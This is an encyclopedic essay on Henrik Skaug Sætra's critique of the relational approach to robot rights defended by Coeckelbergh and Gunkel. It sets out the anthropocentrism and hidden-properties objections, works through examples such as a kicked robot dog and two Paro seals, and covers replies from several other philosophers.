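# Henrik Skaug Sætra's Critique of the Relational Approach to Robot Rights

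## What is the relational approach to robot rights?

The relational approach to robot rights is the view in moral philosophy that a robot's moral standing depends on how it enters into social relations, rather than on inner properties such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. Its best-known defenders are Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, and David Gunkel, a communication scholar at Northern Illinois University. They present it as a way to move beyond the human-centred habits of Western ethics. In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Henrik Skaug Sætra (2021) argued that the approach still centres human values and perspectives, since robots gain standing from how humans relate to them. He also argued that it depends indirectly on properties and can have absurd results in practice.

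The article appeared in September 2021 in the journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. It criticises Gunkel, who edited it, and Coeckelbergh, who reviewed it with the Danish scholar Anne Gerdes. The same three ran the collection it belongs to. In their editorial, *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), they called it an "important counterpoint" to the essays that support relational ethics.

### Moral standing

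An entity has moral standing, or moral status, if others ought to consider it for its own sake when they decide how to act. A farmer may bring a horse in from the rain for the horse's sake, but keeps a tractor dry for the sake of the farm. Philosophers call an entity with moral standing a moral patient. A moral agent is an entity that has duties towards others. A newborn child is a patient but not yet an agent, while most adults are both.

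Sætra, who takes these terms from environmental ethics, adds that an agent must at least appear to have the senses and understanding needed to weigh the claims of others. Few writers have argued that robots are full moral agents, so the dispute over robot rights is mostly about whether robots can be moral patients. Legal status is a separate matter, because a state could treat a robot somewhat like a limited company for practical reasons without implying that anyone owes the robot moral consideration.

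### The properties approach and its critics

Most moral philosophers have settled questions of standing by looking at what an entity is. Coeckelbergh named this the properties approach and reduced it to a short argument, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, restate:

1. Property P suffices for moral status S.
2. Entity E has P.
3. Therefore E has S.

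If P is the capacity to suffer and E is a dog, then the dog has moral standing. Both sides of the robot rights debate use this scheme. Opponents of robot rights deny the second step because they think machines lack consciousness or sentience. Many supporters answer that some machines have the required property or soon will.

Relationalists object to the scheme itself. Gunkel, in a chapter of Loh and Loh's *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (2023), begins with the choice of P, which has changed repeatedly. He borrows an example from the naturalist Aldo Leopold. Odysseus hanged a dozen slave girls, and nobody thought it a question of right and wrong, because the girls were property and only male heads of household had standing. Immanuel Kant later made reason the test, which excluded animals. The philosopher Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, replaced reason with the capacity to suffer.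 Tom Regan, who also defended animals, preferred the test of being a "subject-of-a-life", a creature with wants, beliefs and feelings whose welfare matters to it. Gunkel says Regan's test excludes the great majority of animals.

Even if everyone agreed on a property, they would still have to define it, and Gunkel points out that researchers have no common definition of consciousness. Pain is also hard to define. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once argued that the lack of a settled concept of pain, rather than any limit of engineering, prevents people from building a computer that feels it.

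The property is also hard to detect in another being. Nobody observes another's pain directly. People infer it from behaviour, which a programmer can write into a machine. Brain scans show activity that may accompany sentience, but not sentience itself. Because of this doubt, sceptics can attribute any sign of feeling in a robot to clever programming, and advocates can answer any denial by pointing to future machines.

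The complaints about definition and detection concern what people can know. A defender of the properties approach can accept all of Gunkel's doubts and still hold that moral standing depends on properties, just as a doctor who cannot tell whether a patient is in pain does not conclude that pain is irrelevant to the treatment. The history of discarded criteria can also be read as progress, with people replacing bad properties with better ones. Gunkel grants that the problem of other minds may have a solution, and claims only that there is enough doubt to leave any verdict on a machine tentative. To get from there to a relational theory, he and Coeckelbergh need a positive account of where moral standing comes from, and each offers one.

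### Coeckelbergh: the robot as it appears

Coeckelbergh gave his account in a 2010 article, which Jamie Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, identifies as apparently the first work on the subject to use the term "social-relational". Coeckelbergh dropped the demand for certain knowledge of what a robot really is. He focused instead on how its features appear to people in a concrete relation with it, and in the wider social structures around that relation. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies things as people experience them. He held that nobody has access to a robot apart from experience of it, so moral thinking has to work with the robot as people experience it. Features still matter on this view, but only as they appear to people, and the two relationalists later used this point in answering Sætra.

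It therefore makes little sense to talk about the rights of robots in general. A companion robot and a welding arm may share most of their parts but have quite different relations to the people around them. Coeckelbergh expected the approach to yield obligations weaker than rights, owed to some robots in some settings. He did not think anyone could list these obligations in advance, without considering the relations in which they arise.

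In his 2012 book *Growing Moral Relations*, Coeckelbergh examined how people ascribe moral status. He argued that social relations, language and technology shape how a person sees something before that person judges whether it counts morally. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh illustrate this with industrial farming, where people define animals as raw material for food and clothing. Someone who knows pigs only in that way sees a pig as a "what" rather than a "who", and a list of the pig's mental capacities will not by itself change that. In 2023, Coeckelbergh went further and argued that declarations of moral status help to create the status they declare.

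### Gunkel: the demand that comes first

Gunkel came to the subject earlier, in a 2006 article, and by a different route. His book *Robot Rights* (2018) works through the available positions. The Times Higher Education review *Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel* lists four: robots cannot have rights and so should not have them; they can and should; they can but should not; and they cannot but still should. Gunkel found that none of these resolves the question, and he instead proposes considering whether robots should have rights before considering whether they can.

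Gunkel took the idea from Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before knowledge. For Levinas, anyone who encounters another already faces a demand, and has to respond to it before knowing what the other is. By the "face" of the other, he meant the event of facing someone, not a set of features. Gunkel adds that people decide in practice who counts, and afterwards "find" in those they have accepted the properties that seem to justify the decision.

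Levinas did not apply these ideas to machines. Sætra notes that Gunkel wants to "break free from the gravitational pull" of Levinas's own human-centred reading. Jacques Derrida and other readers of Levinas had already extended the category of the other beyond human beings.

Gunkel cites experiments as evidence, including Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's finding that people treat computers in many ways as they treat other people, regardless of what they know about how the machine works. Later studies found that people feel concern for robots when they see someone abuse them. These results support Gunkel's claim that people respond socially to a machine before they ask about its inner states, but they do not show that the response is a good guide to what anyone owes a robot. Harris describes a 2005 experiment that illustrates this gap, in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues told participants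 to give a robot electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot but still went up to the maximum voltage when the experimenter urged them on.

Coeckelbergh examines the conditions under which people come to see something as mattering, and has put less weight on the standing of machines as such. Gunkel focuses on the other who confronts a person and on the response that person owes. This difference bears on Sætra's critique, because an objection to grounding standing in human perception fits Coeckelbergh's wording better than Gunkel's, where the demand is supposed to come from outside the perceiver. The two began separately, and Coeckelbergh's first papers did not cite Gunkel, but in 2013 each reviewed the other's book, and they have since written together. Sætra treats them as one tradition, along with Raya Jones and Joshua Gellers, and sets aside their finer differences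 because his question is about what they share.

### A robot dog in the house

A family's robot dog has greeted them at the door for six years. A visitor kicks it, and it whimpers. Has the visitor wronged the dog?

Someone who follows the properties approach first picks a property, such as sentience, and then checks whether the robot dog has it. The whimper is poor evidence of sentience because a programmer put it there. Without better evidence, they would conclude that the dog has no moral standing and that the visitor has at most wronged the family by damaging something they own and are fond of. The same conclusion would apply to every robot of that model, in any house. If researchers one day showed the model to be sentient, every copy would gain moral standing at once, whether or not anyone loved it.

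Coeckelbergh would look at the household's relationship with the dog. The dog has a name, the family calls it "she", and it takes the place of a living pet. It appears to them as a companion, and that may be enough for a modest obligation, such as not kicking it for fun. A second family that uses the same model as a burglar alarm may owe it less. He would also ask how the first family came to see the machine as a companion, and how the habit of calling such things "just a machine" affects the visitor's view of it.

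In Gunkel's view, when a robot dog whimpers, everyone in the room has to respond before anybody has settled what goes on inside the machine, and ignoring it is also a response. People say "It's only a robot" or "you hurt her" afterwards, to justify how they responded. Gunkel writes in *Robot Rights*, in a passage quoted in a review for LSE, that people experience a domestic robot first in relation to themselves, as they do other people, animals and the natural environment. This does not guarantee the dog any standing, but it makes the people in the room answerable for deciding whether it has any.

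In 2003, Batya Friedman and colleagues studied what owners of AIBO, a robotic dog, wrote in online discussion forums. According to Harris, 12% of the members affirmed that AIBO had moral standing, and about 3% wrote that it had rights or should have them. The researchers counted only what members chose to write, so those who never raised the subject did not necessarily reject the idea. On the properties approach, these figures measure opinion and do not settle whether AIBO has moral standing. A relationalist cannot dismiss them as easily, because relationalists hold that a robot's standing comes from how people relate to it.

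### The quarrel behind the article

Some critics think the whole discussion of robot rights is a mistake. Sætra had in mind the case made by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk in *Robot Rights?* (2020). They argue that robots are not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or refuse rights. In their view, being human means living and acting through a body among other people. Artefacts are part of that life, as a cane is part of how a blind person finds the way, but they have no such life of their own.

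They criticise both relationalists, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. They object that, on Coeckelbergh's view, perceiving a robot as an intelligent other is as valid as perceiving it as a mere machine. Against Gunkel, they argue that a social robot is as cold as any machine, or as warm as a car or an espresso machine that somebody loves. People may have good reason to look after such things out of respect for those who made or gave them. They also object to arguments that place robots at the end of a list of the excluded, after slaves and women, because they think such a list dehumanises the people on it without humanising the robot.

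Birhane and van Dijk compare the case of the kicked robot dog to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving painful shocks to a man who was actually an actor. Some participants suffered badly from what they thought they had done, but the actor was unharmed. Birhane and van Dijk argue that cruelty to a robot may likewise degrade the person who commits it, and a society may have reason to discourage it, but the robot suffers no injustice. They also argue that debate about robot rights draws attention away from biased systems, exploited workers and the loss of privacy, which harm people now.

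Some defenders of robot rights call such opponents human chauvinists, meaning people who favour humans over other beings without a morally relevant reason. Sætra reports that these defenders also portray their opponents as backward and ignorant of history. Gunkel charges that human-centred reasoning has a record of excluding human beings as well as machines. Birhane and van Dijk accept the word "anthropocentric", writing "yes, this is exactly the point", because their concern is the welfare of human beings.

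Sætra takes neither side. He rejects the assumption that ethicists must deal with the most serious problem before they may study any other, and he leaves open whether the relational approach is better than its rivals. He disputes the chauvinism charge's assumption that opponents of the relational approach are human-centred and relationalists are not, because a theory can admit robots to the moral community and still let only humans decide who belongs to it.

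## Does the relational approach still put humans at the centre?

Sætra accepts that the relational approach can give standing to non-humans. His first objection depends on a distinction, taken from the environmental philosopher John Nolt, between two meanings of "anthropocentric". One concerns which beings count, and the other concerns where their value comes from. Environmental ethicists had long argued over whether a forest or a river matters apart from its use to people, and Sætra thinks the debate about robots continues that argument.

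### Kinds of anthropocentrism

Ethical anthropocentrism is a view about who counts. In its strict form only humans deserve moral consideration, and in milder forms some other things deserve a little. Sætra's example is the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's thesis that robots should be slaves, which allows that a robot may be very useful but denies that it has any worth of its own. (Bryson has since backed away from the word "slaves" because of its history, as Gellers (2020), in *Rights for Robots*, notes.)

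Axiological anthropocentrism is a view about value that puts humans at the centre and holds that everything else has value according to how it serves human needs. In an old version, the world is a ladder on which water serves plants, plants serve animals and animals serve humans. The view can still support protecting robot dogs if the aim is to keep people from becoming crueller, because the protection is then for people's sake. Sætra stresses that axiological anthropocentrism allows a much larger moral community than ethical anthropocentrism, since humans can find value in almost anything, including in granting standing to others.

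Both views have opposites. Defenders of animal rights reject ethical anthropocentrism, arguing that humans are not special enough to be the only beings with rights. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, who developed deep ecology, went further, holding that living things have value simply by being what they are. In his view, even midges and ticks have the same right to flourish as people.

Someone who rejects axiological anthropocentrism holds that human values are not the only values, because things can go well or badly for other creatures too. A burn is bad for a mouse whether or not any human cares. The best-known view of this kind is sentientism, which bases moral standing on the capacity for pleasure and pain. Other versions base it on a creature's preferences or on an objective account of its welfare.

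### The first objection

With these terms in place, Sætra's argument runs in four steps:

1. On the relational approach, an entity's moral standing comes from how others treat it, rather than from what it is.
2. Humans do the treating, and the perceiving that guides it.
3. So human perception and treatment determine the standing of everything else.
4. A theory in which humans determine the value of other things is a form of axiological anthropocentrism.

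Sætra concludes that Gunkel has only moved from ethical to axiological anthropocentrism, and he draws the same conclusion about the whole relational tradition.

Sætra adds the prefix "neo-" because the theory differs from older kinds of anthropocentrism. Its defenders do not claim that humans are superior or appeal to a robot's usefulness, and they present their view as a remedy for human-centred ethics. They also reject the usual alternatives, such as inherent value or the equal worth of all living things. On Sætra's reading, standing then depends only on human relations and perceptions.

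Gunkel had already made a similar complaint about Kate Darling, who studies how people interact with robots. Darling proposed laws to protect social robots, along the lines of animal welfare statutes. People readily see feelings in these machines, and it upsets them to watch someone abuse one. Gellers mentions a 2016 Boston Dynamics video in which a man strikes a humanoid robot with a hockey stick, and viewers left many sympathetic comments. Gunkel objected that on Darling's proposal "what ultimately matters is how 'we' see things", which made it anthropocentric and turned others into instruments. Sætra says the same objection applies to Gunkel. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh give him more support in their 2025 chapter, where they write, "What ultimately matters is how we interact with these technologies and perceive them."

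However, only part of the objection applies to relationalists. Darling wants to protect robots largely because of what abusing them does to people, so protecting them is a means to a human end. Relationalists rely on human perception as much as Darling does, but they say that people can owe something to the robot itself, so they do not treat it as an instrument in the way Gunkel complained of.

Sætra's other supporting point is that these relations are one-sided. Relationalists in robot ethics consider how humans perceive and treat a machine, and what happens inside the machine seems to make no difference. He contrasts this with care ethics, which starts from relationships and treats mutuality as essential to them in its work on animals. Building on ecofeminism, the philosopher Clare Palmer derives responsibilities to animals from actual interactions with them, whereas robot relationalists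 often rely on more abstract ideas about the relations humans could form. Næss described all beings, including humans, as nodes in a single field of relations. He thought people who came to see themselves this way would identify with the other nodes and recognise their value.

These traditions do not offer robots much. Sætra notes that artificial life has no obvious place in Næss's field, and that critics fault care ethics for failing to reach strangers. A relationship can also matter morally without being mutual. Parents owe a newborn a great deal even though it cannot return their care. But a newborn feels hunger and comfort, and Sætra's complaint is strongest if it is that the theory leaves out anything like these feelings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach replaces one-way imposition with "mutual recognition", but they do not explain how a robot would recognise anyone.

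### Judge and jury

Other readers had noticed the same problem. Ignas Kalpokas, who reviewed *Robot Rights* for LSE, wrote that Gunkel's approach remains anthropocentric because it needs a human subject to experience the encounter. Gellers, whom Sætra counts among the relationalists, wrote in 2020 that Coeckelbergh "does not avoid the charge of anthropocentrism".

Nicholas Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, developed the point into an argument against Gunkel. In 2012 Gunkel complained that humans write the membership rules for personhood and then act as "both judge and jury" on who qualifies. Barrow grants that Gunkel has given up these rules, since a relationalist takes each case as it comes, without fixed criteria, and Gunkel allows that anything might take on a face. But Barrow argues that a human still assesses each case. The human reflects on whether the relationship with the robot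 is good enough, and also shapes that relationship by deciding whether to invite the robot into the home. Barrow adds that Coeckelbergh himself saw the tension in 2012, when he wrote that Gunkel wants to avoid "anthropocentric domination" and yet "thinks that it is up to us to decide".

Barrow discusses Boomer, a military robot that a group of soldiers honoured with a funeral and two medals. He uses the case to defend relationalists against Birhane and van Dijk, who say that people treat artefacts well out of respect for their makers. The soldiers honoured Boomer for what it had been to them, and would not have done the same for another robot of that model. The example also illustrates his criticism, since Boomer had no part in deciding whether it was special.

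Barrow concludes from this that Gunkel's theory gives humans preferential treatment over other beings, but that does not follow. A magistrate who decides a dispute between two strangers has power over both of them, but has not favoured herself. To show that a theory favours humans, a critic has to show that its verdicts favour them, and relationalists may well reach verdicts that leave people worse off for a robot's sake.

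### Finding standing and creating it

A related difficulty is that Sætra's argument needs the stronger claim that, for relationalists, human responses create moral standing, much as a vote in parliament turns a bill into law. It is not enough that people work out which things have standing, as astronomers work out which planets have moons. Everyone who does ethics has to work things out, including Peter Singer, so every theory would then be anthropocentric.

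Coeckelbergh's work provides good evidence for this. On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the philosopher John Danaher discussed a 2014 article in which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh identified two conditions for including an animal in the moral community: people give it a name, and they bring it into the house. In Singer's view, a nameless cow in a field already has standing because it can suffer, and a farmer who ignores this is making a mistake. If naming an animal and bringing it indoors help to create its standing, it is harder to say what the farmer has got wrong. Danaher concluded that the relational approach makes humans "far more central" to moral status than Singer's or Regan's theory does. He also worried that it would make indifference to the cow easier to excuse.

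Gunkel and Coeckelbergh said in the 2014 article that their analysis of these conditions did not prescribe how to treat farm animals. They also want to use it to criticise practices that exclude animals, such as industrial farming. But that criticism works only if the animals have some claim on people that people ignore when they farm this way. If the animals would have that claim even when everyone ignored it, it cannot come from how people treat them.

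Gunkel's version is harder for Sætra to classify. If the other's demand comes first, as Gunkel holds, the human is answering it and may answer it badly. Sætra replies that appealing to Levinas does not truly recognise the other for its own sake, because the human experience of the other still determines its value. Gunkel's wording sometimes supports this reading. In the 2025 chapter, moral status depends on how the other stands in relation to us and "how we decide to respond", and the status of an AI system is a "socially constructed recognition". If our decision determines moral status, then humans create it. If the other's demand determines it, step 3 of Sætra's argument fails, but Gunkel then has to explain where a robot's demand comes from, if not from the people around it.

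Even if humans create standing, it may be wrong to call the theory axiological anthropocentrism. Sætra introduces that term for theories that value things by how they serve human needs, and he acknowledges that relationalists don't appeal to those needs. People can create obligations that serve someone else. Someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants creates a duty, but owes it to the neighbour and has to keep it even when it becomes a nuisance. A family that has lived with a robot dog for years might similarly have created an obligation that it owes to the dog.

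Elsewhere in the article, Sætra describes axiological anthropocentrism more broadly, as valuing things according to how valuable humans perceive them to be. The relational approach fits this description much better, but other theories may fit it too. Sætra suggests that a theory which selects a widely shared trait, such as sentience, might be axiologically anthropocentric, although he later lists sentientism among the non-anthropocentric views. If it is enough that humans chose the trait, the label no longer separates relationalists from most of their rivals. Gellers uses an even broader typology by Steve Torrance, in which any view that privileges "relations with humans" is anthropocentric. By that definition, Sætra is plainly right that the relational approach is anthropocentric, but this does not show that anything is wrong with it.

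The objection succeeds against the claim that relationalists have left the human point of view behind. In Coeckelbergh's case, it also shows that human practices help to create the moral standing they seem to recognise. It does not show that relationalists value robots only for what robots do for people.

Sætra is less clear about whether the relational approach escapes the charge of human chauvinism. In his conclusion he writes that relationalism may not take us past anthropocentrism, "but it does take us past human chauvinism". Two paragraphs later he says that relationalists who accepted his labels would have to give up some of the approach's supposed advantages, including the escape from human chauvinism. His last sentence allows that the approach "may not be chauvinistic". These statements are inconsistent. The first is better supported, because a theory can make human relations decisive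 without favouring humans for no good reason. If it is right, relationalists can keep this advantage.

### Accepting a human standpoint

Relationalists could accept that their approach is anthropocentric and deny that this is a fault. Danaher defended the properties approach in a similar way. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh complained that its supporters begin with traits humans clearly have and then ask which animals are similar enough to have moral standing. Danaher thought this starting point was unavoidable and so not a fatal problem. Relationalists could use the same defence, but they would then have to drop the complaint, which is one of their main reasons for rejecting the properties approach.

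Sætra himself recommends something close to this. He says that anthropocentrism is not necessarily bad, citing the environmental philosophers Eugene Hargrove and Tim Hayward. Hargrove's "weak anthropocentrism" is the view that all valuing happens from a human standpoint, but people can still value other things for their own sake. Hayward argued that the real problems are human chauvinism and speciesism, the habit of preferring one's own species for morally arbitrary reasons. Sætra suggests that relationalists call their theory weakly anthropocentric and explain why that is better than the strong kind. Barrow also thinks they could admit to anthropocentrism without greatly harming their position.

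Hargrove's term would make the debate clearer, but it does not quite describe the relational approach. A weak anthropocentrist can say that a whale no human has ever met matters for its own sake, because the human standpoint is that of the person valuing the whale, and the whale needs no relationship with anyone. For a relationalist, moral standing is supposed to come from the relationship. Relationalists who adopted the term would still have to defend that claim, and supporters of the properties approach could adopt the term without accepting it.

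### Who is included in "us"?

Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente, thinks the approach is too human-centred because it is not relational enough. In *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), she calls Coeckelbergh and Gunkel "modestly" relational. In her reading, they let people treat a robot as if it had certain mental capacities, so human traits remain the model even though nobody has to prove that the robot has them. She also thinks they picture humans and robots as separate things that later enter a relationship.

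Puzio calls her alternative "eco-relational". "Eco" comes from the Greek word for house, and she means the whole house that humans share with animals and machines. She avoids "environment" because it suggests surroundings with a human in the middle. She argues that abilities such as intelligence are things beings do, with particular bodies and in particular places, and that humans do them together with non-humans. Birds return to feeding spots using a felt sense of their surroundings, which she counts as a kind of knowledge. She holds that a surgeon operating with a robot is taking part in a joint action, because the robot changes how the team communicates and makes new procedures possible.

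If Puzio is right, Sætra's second step is too simple, because tools, animals and machines have already partly shaped the human who perceives and treats the robot. But this changes our understanding of how people act more than our understanding of who has moral standing. A scalpel shapes what a surgeon can do, yet few people would conclude that anyone owes it moral consideration. Puzio accepts that we still have to work out which relationships are morally valuable and whether any protection for non-humans follows from them.

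In a commentary on Puzio, *Not Ecological Enough*, Gellers (2024) argued that she misrepresents the existing relational literature, and that a properly ecological ethic would bring machines into the moral universe through their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. He also offered a reading of Coeckelbergh that would answer Sætra's objection directly. Coeckelbergh had written that properties matter as they appear "to us", and Gellers takes this "us" to include the non-human world, in which case humans would not be the only ones whose perceptions count. In her reply, *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, Puzio (2024) called the idea interesting but vague, and asked how it would work and what would make it genuinely non-anthropocentric. She also doubted that it is productive to look for animals' supposed perspective on properties.

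Coeckelbergh's own wording counts against Gellers here. In the 2010 passage that Sætra quotes, features appear to us "in the context of the concrete human-robot relations", and it is hard to read that "us" as including a river or a cat. Gellers's idea works better as a proposal for changing the theory. Defenders of the changed theory would need to explain, for example, whether a robot dog gains any standing when the family's cat gets used to sleeping beside it.

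Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do not address the objection in their 2025 chapter surveying the debate. They list the avoidance of anthropocentric bias among the approach's strengths because it can include animals, ecosystems and machines. This answers a charge of ethical anthropocentrism, which Sætra never made. In discussing their critics, they cover relativism and the role of properties, and quote Sætra on properties, but omit his charge that the approach rests entirely on human perception. Gunkel's book *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023) is about a different problem, the division of the world into persons and things. Smith (2023) mentions no reply to Sætra in a review of the book, and describes Gunkel's ultimate concern as getting humans to take responsibility for what they make. Gunkel could develop this into a reply, since people can have a special responsibility without being the only source of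 value. Critics continue to make the charge. *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) lists both anthropocentric bias and dependence on human recognition among its five objections to the approach.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh remark in the 2025 chapter that the interactions of excluded entities "with humans and other beings" might give rise to moral duties. This could help the relational approach, because Sætra's second step would be false if relations among non-humans could ground standing. But they do not develop the suggestion, and their discussion of robots and AI returns to how people perceive and interact with them.

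## Does the relational approach depend on properties after all?

How people respond to a machine depends partly on its properties. The family with the robot dog grew fond of it partly because it whimpers and comes to the door, and they would probably have been less fond of a toaster. Sætra's second objection is that anyone who bases moral standing on such responses is relying on the machine's properties. He calls relationalism a "camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach".

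### The second objection

Relationalists say a robot's inner workings can be left aside. For it to have moral standing, it is enough that it acts in ways that let it take part in social life with humans. Sætra replies that how a robot acts, and how people relate to it, depends on its properties, so if standing depends on relations, it also depends on properties.

Sætra first writes that an entity's properties determine how people relate to it, then falls back on the milder claim, which Gellers accepts, that properties significantly influence how people relate to it. The milder claim is hard to deny, but the stronger one is false, since two families can buy the same model of robot dog and one can treat it as a pet while the other treats it as a burglar alarm.

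Sætra adds that the relational approach will often give standing to the same entities as an approach based on properties. Someone may decide to ignore a thing's species and judge it only by how they relate to it, but then find that they relate in the right way only to beings with human properties.

This is a fair warning, but the overlap between the relational and properties approaches is far from complete. In a section of his 2010 article headed *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh proposed comparing how people relate to pigs in meat production with how they relate to pets. A pig may feel pain as keenly as a dog, yet most people who keep dogs treat the two very differently. Sætra also grants that relationalism avoids what he calls biological chauvinism, the assumption that only living things can count morally. He thinks this helps explain why the approach became popular in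 robot ethics, where designers now build machines with the properties that encourage people to bond with them.

He then asks whether relationalists mean the properties a robot has or the ones it seems to have. If a relationship requires a real capacity to reciprocate, he thinks even the most sophisticated robots modelled on living things do not qualify. If an apparent capacity is enough, robots can qualify, but so can anything else that people imagine has feelings.

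### Two Paros

Paro is a robot shaped like a baby seal. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) describes how some people find its responses to them soothing. Sætra uses Paro to ask which relations give a robot standing. Suppose a woman in a care home has stroked and talked to the same Paro every day for two years, while an identical one lies in its box in the storeroom.

If only actual relations count, a woman attached to her Paro, a robot seal, owes something to it and nothing to another Paro still in its box. If potential relations count too, every Paro has moral standing, because people could become attached to any of them. But that standing then depends on something all Paros share, and Sætra says this brings back the properties approach.

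Relationalists have not clearly chosen between these options. Gunkel says that people confer moral consideration "in the face of actual social relationships and interactions" (quoted in Lima et al., 2021, *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*). Coeckelbergh also tied obligations to particular relations, but he allowed that people may experience a relation "in practice or in imagination", and someone can easily imagine befriending the Paro in the box. Nyholm and colleagues define the relational view to include both how people relate to robots and how they are disposed to relate to them.

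Actual relations make a moral difference. A father owes his daughter bedtime stories that he does not owe the girl next door, but he would still wrong the girl next door if he hurt her. Both children already have moral standing, and the relationship gives him additional duties to his daughter. Supporters of the properties approach can accept this. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that people would probably owe more to artificial minds like our own than to human strangers, without suggesting that the strangers lack moral standing.

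A relationalist who counts only actual relations has to go further and say that the Paro in the box has no standing at all. Few people would mind that conclusion about a toy seal, but it is much harder to accept about a stray dog that nobody has met and that feels pain as much as a family pet does. Gunkel could answer that the stray makes a demand on the first person who comes across it. The boxed Paro would then make one on whoever opens the box. But a hammer in the same box presumably would not, and if the difference is that Paro has eyes and cries out, Gunkel is appealing to its properties.

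Basing standing on potential relations avoids the problem of the stray, and Sætra is right that it makes standing depend on a property. But the property is unusual, because whether people can bond with Paro depends on people as well as on Paro. If humans lost their fondness for baby seals, every Paro would lose the property without changing physically. Peter Singer's criterion, the capacity to suffer, is different because a dog can suffer regardless of how people feel about dogs.

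The word "property" can also be used too broadly. Being the companion of a woman in a care home is a property of her Paro in the loose sense in which being north of Paris is a property of Brussels. If such relations count as properties, anyone can turn every theory of moral standing into a properties approach by putting the relation in the place of P in the three-step argument. Sætra's objection is interesting only if it concerns the properties an entity has in itself. Two identical Paros must then have the same standing on the properties approach, but they can differ in standing on a theory of actual relations, so the two theories are distinct.

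The same test separates relationalism from John Danaher's ethical behaviourism, which Sætra links to it. Danaher holds that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, people should treat it as having that status, whatever goes on inside it. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* discusses both approaches as minimalist views of moral status. But a behaviourist has to treat two robots the same if they behave the same way, even if the woman is attached to only one of them.

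### Concepts that change

Gunkel sees relationalism's ability to take account of changing social relations as an advantage. Sætra answers that the properties approach can do this too. He argues that rationality, sentience and consciousness are also social constructs, and that as people's ideas of them change, so does the list of who has moral worth.

The answer shows that supporters of the properties approach can change their minds, but they can show this while conceding less. Suppose biologists come to agree that crabs feel pain. Someone who thinks sentience matters would say that crabs had always deserved moral consideration and that cooks used to wrong them without knowing it. This would be harder to say if sentience were a social construct, because the crabs might have become sentient only when people revised the concept. Supporters of the properties approach would do better to say that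 only our ideas about pain change, but Coeckelbergh thinks that moral consideration itself is subject to change. Both sides can explain why a society treats crabs differently after such a discovery, but they disagree about whether the earlier treatment was a mistake.

### Criticism from Nyholm and Safdari

The philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts much of Gunkel's account. In a passage from his 2020 book *Humans and Robots* that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, he says Gunkel is probably right that people don't usually list someone's non-moral properties first and then work out how to treat them. But he thinks properties, especially mental ones, still help to determine which treatment is appropriate.

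Nyholm's account of human psychology helps to explain why he separates these two matters. According to Durt (2022), in a review of *Humans and Robots*, Nyholm thinks people naturally explain behaviour by mental states, even when the behaviour is a robot's. He also distinguishes quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and says the two can conflict when someone intuitively sees a robot as a person but concludes on reflection that it is not one. Suppose a woman hears crying from a pram and runs to help, but finds a talking doll. She was right to run before checking, but she has no reason to comfort the doll once she knows what it is. Whether there was a baby in the pram still mattered, even though she responded before she knew. This objection is harder to answer than Sætra's, because Nyholm can accept everything Gunkel says about the order in which people respond and judge.

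Abootaleb Safdari criticises Coeckelbergh from the opposite direction, wanting a more thoroughly relational theory. In "An Outline of Enactive Relationalism in the Philosophy of Robotics" (2025), he calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" because it risks returning to the properties approach. Coeckelbergh's wording gives him some grounds for this. The 2010 article keeps an entity's features as "criteria on which we base our moral consideration", though only as people experience them. A critic can therefore replace "has P" with "appears to have P" in the three-step argument without changing the rest.

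Safdari's alternative draws on enactivism, a theory of the mind set out in the book *The Embodied Mind*. Its defenders reject the idea that thinking consists of building inner pictures of a world that is already there. *The Enactive Approach* (2017) defines enaction as a continuing process in which an agent is coupled to its environment through sensing and moving. What is relevant to the agent emerges from this activity. Safdari applied related ideas to trust in an earlier paper, *From Basic Empathy to Basic Trust in Human-Robot Relation* (2023). He distinguished the trust people reach by weighing evidence from a more basic trust they experience within a relationship, and argued that people can develop the basic kind with a robot through a long and complicated history of interaction.

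Such an account would base moral standing on what the woman and her Paro have done together over two years, rather than on the features she sees in it. That would explain why her Paro differs from the boxed one. Properties would still matter, since a Paro that could not react to her touch would have given her much less to respond to. The account would also need an argument that a shared history creates a duty to the robot as well as an attachment to it.

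### Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's reply

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer Sætra, Nyholm and Safdari in their 2025 chapter. They say all three assume that relationalists want or need to get rid of properties, when relationalists only give properties a different role. They cite Gellers, who pointed out that Coeckelbergh leaves room for "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" within a social setting.

They then describe this role by reversing the usual order. As Gunkel had already argued, people first respond to another being and afterwards find properties that justify the response, which they then take to have been their reason from the start. The chapter borrows the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "retroactively (presup)posited" to describe this. For example, a family might take in a robot dog, name it, and later say they couldn't throw it out because it is loyal.

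The two relationalists support the reversal with Kant's idea that people can know things only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. They argue that whatever people say a robot is in itself is something people have projected onto it after the fact.

They therefore say that Sætra's conclusion follows only if one assumes the usual order, in which properties come before social interaction. They think it just as likely that philosophers have mistaken an effect of social interaction for its cause. If so, the properties approach is, and always has been, a "camouflaged variety of relationalism".

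The two parts of this reply are hard to reconcile. If people use apparent features as criteria for moral consideration, as Coeckelbergh wrote in 2010, they must notice the features before they decide. But if people project the features afterwards to justify a decision, the features cannot have guided it. Coeckelbergh could say that earlier relations shape what people notice, and that each influences the other over time. This is plausible, but it no longer simply reverses the order of features and decision, and it means that people respond partly to properties after all.

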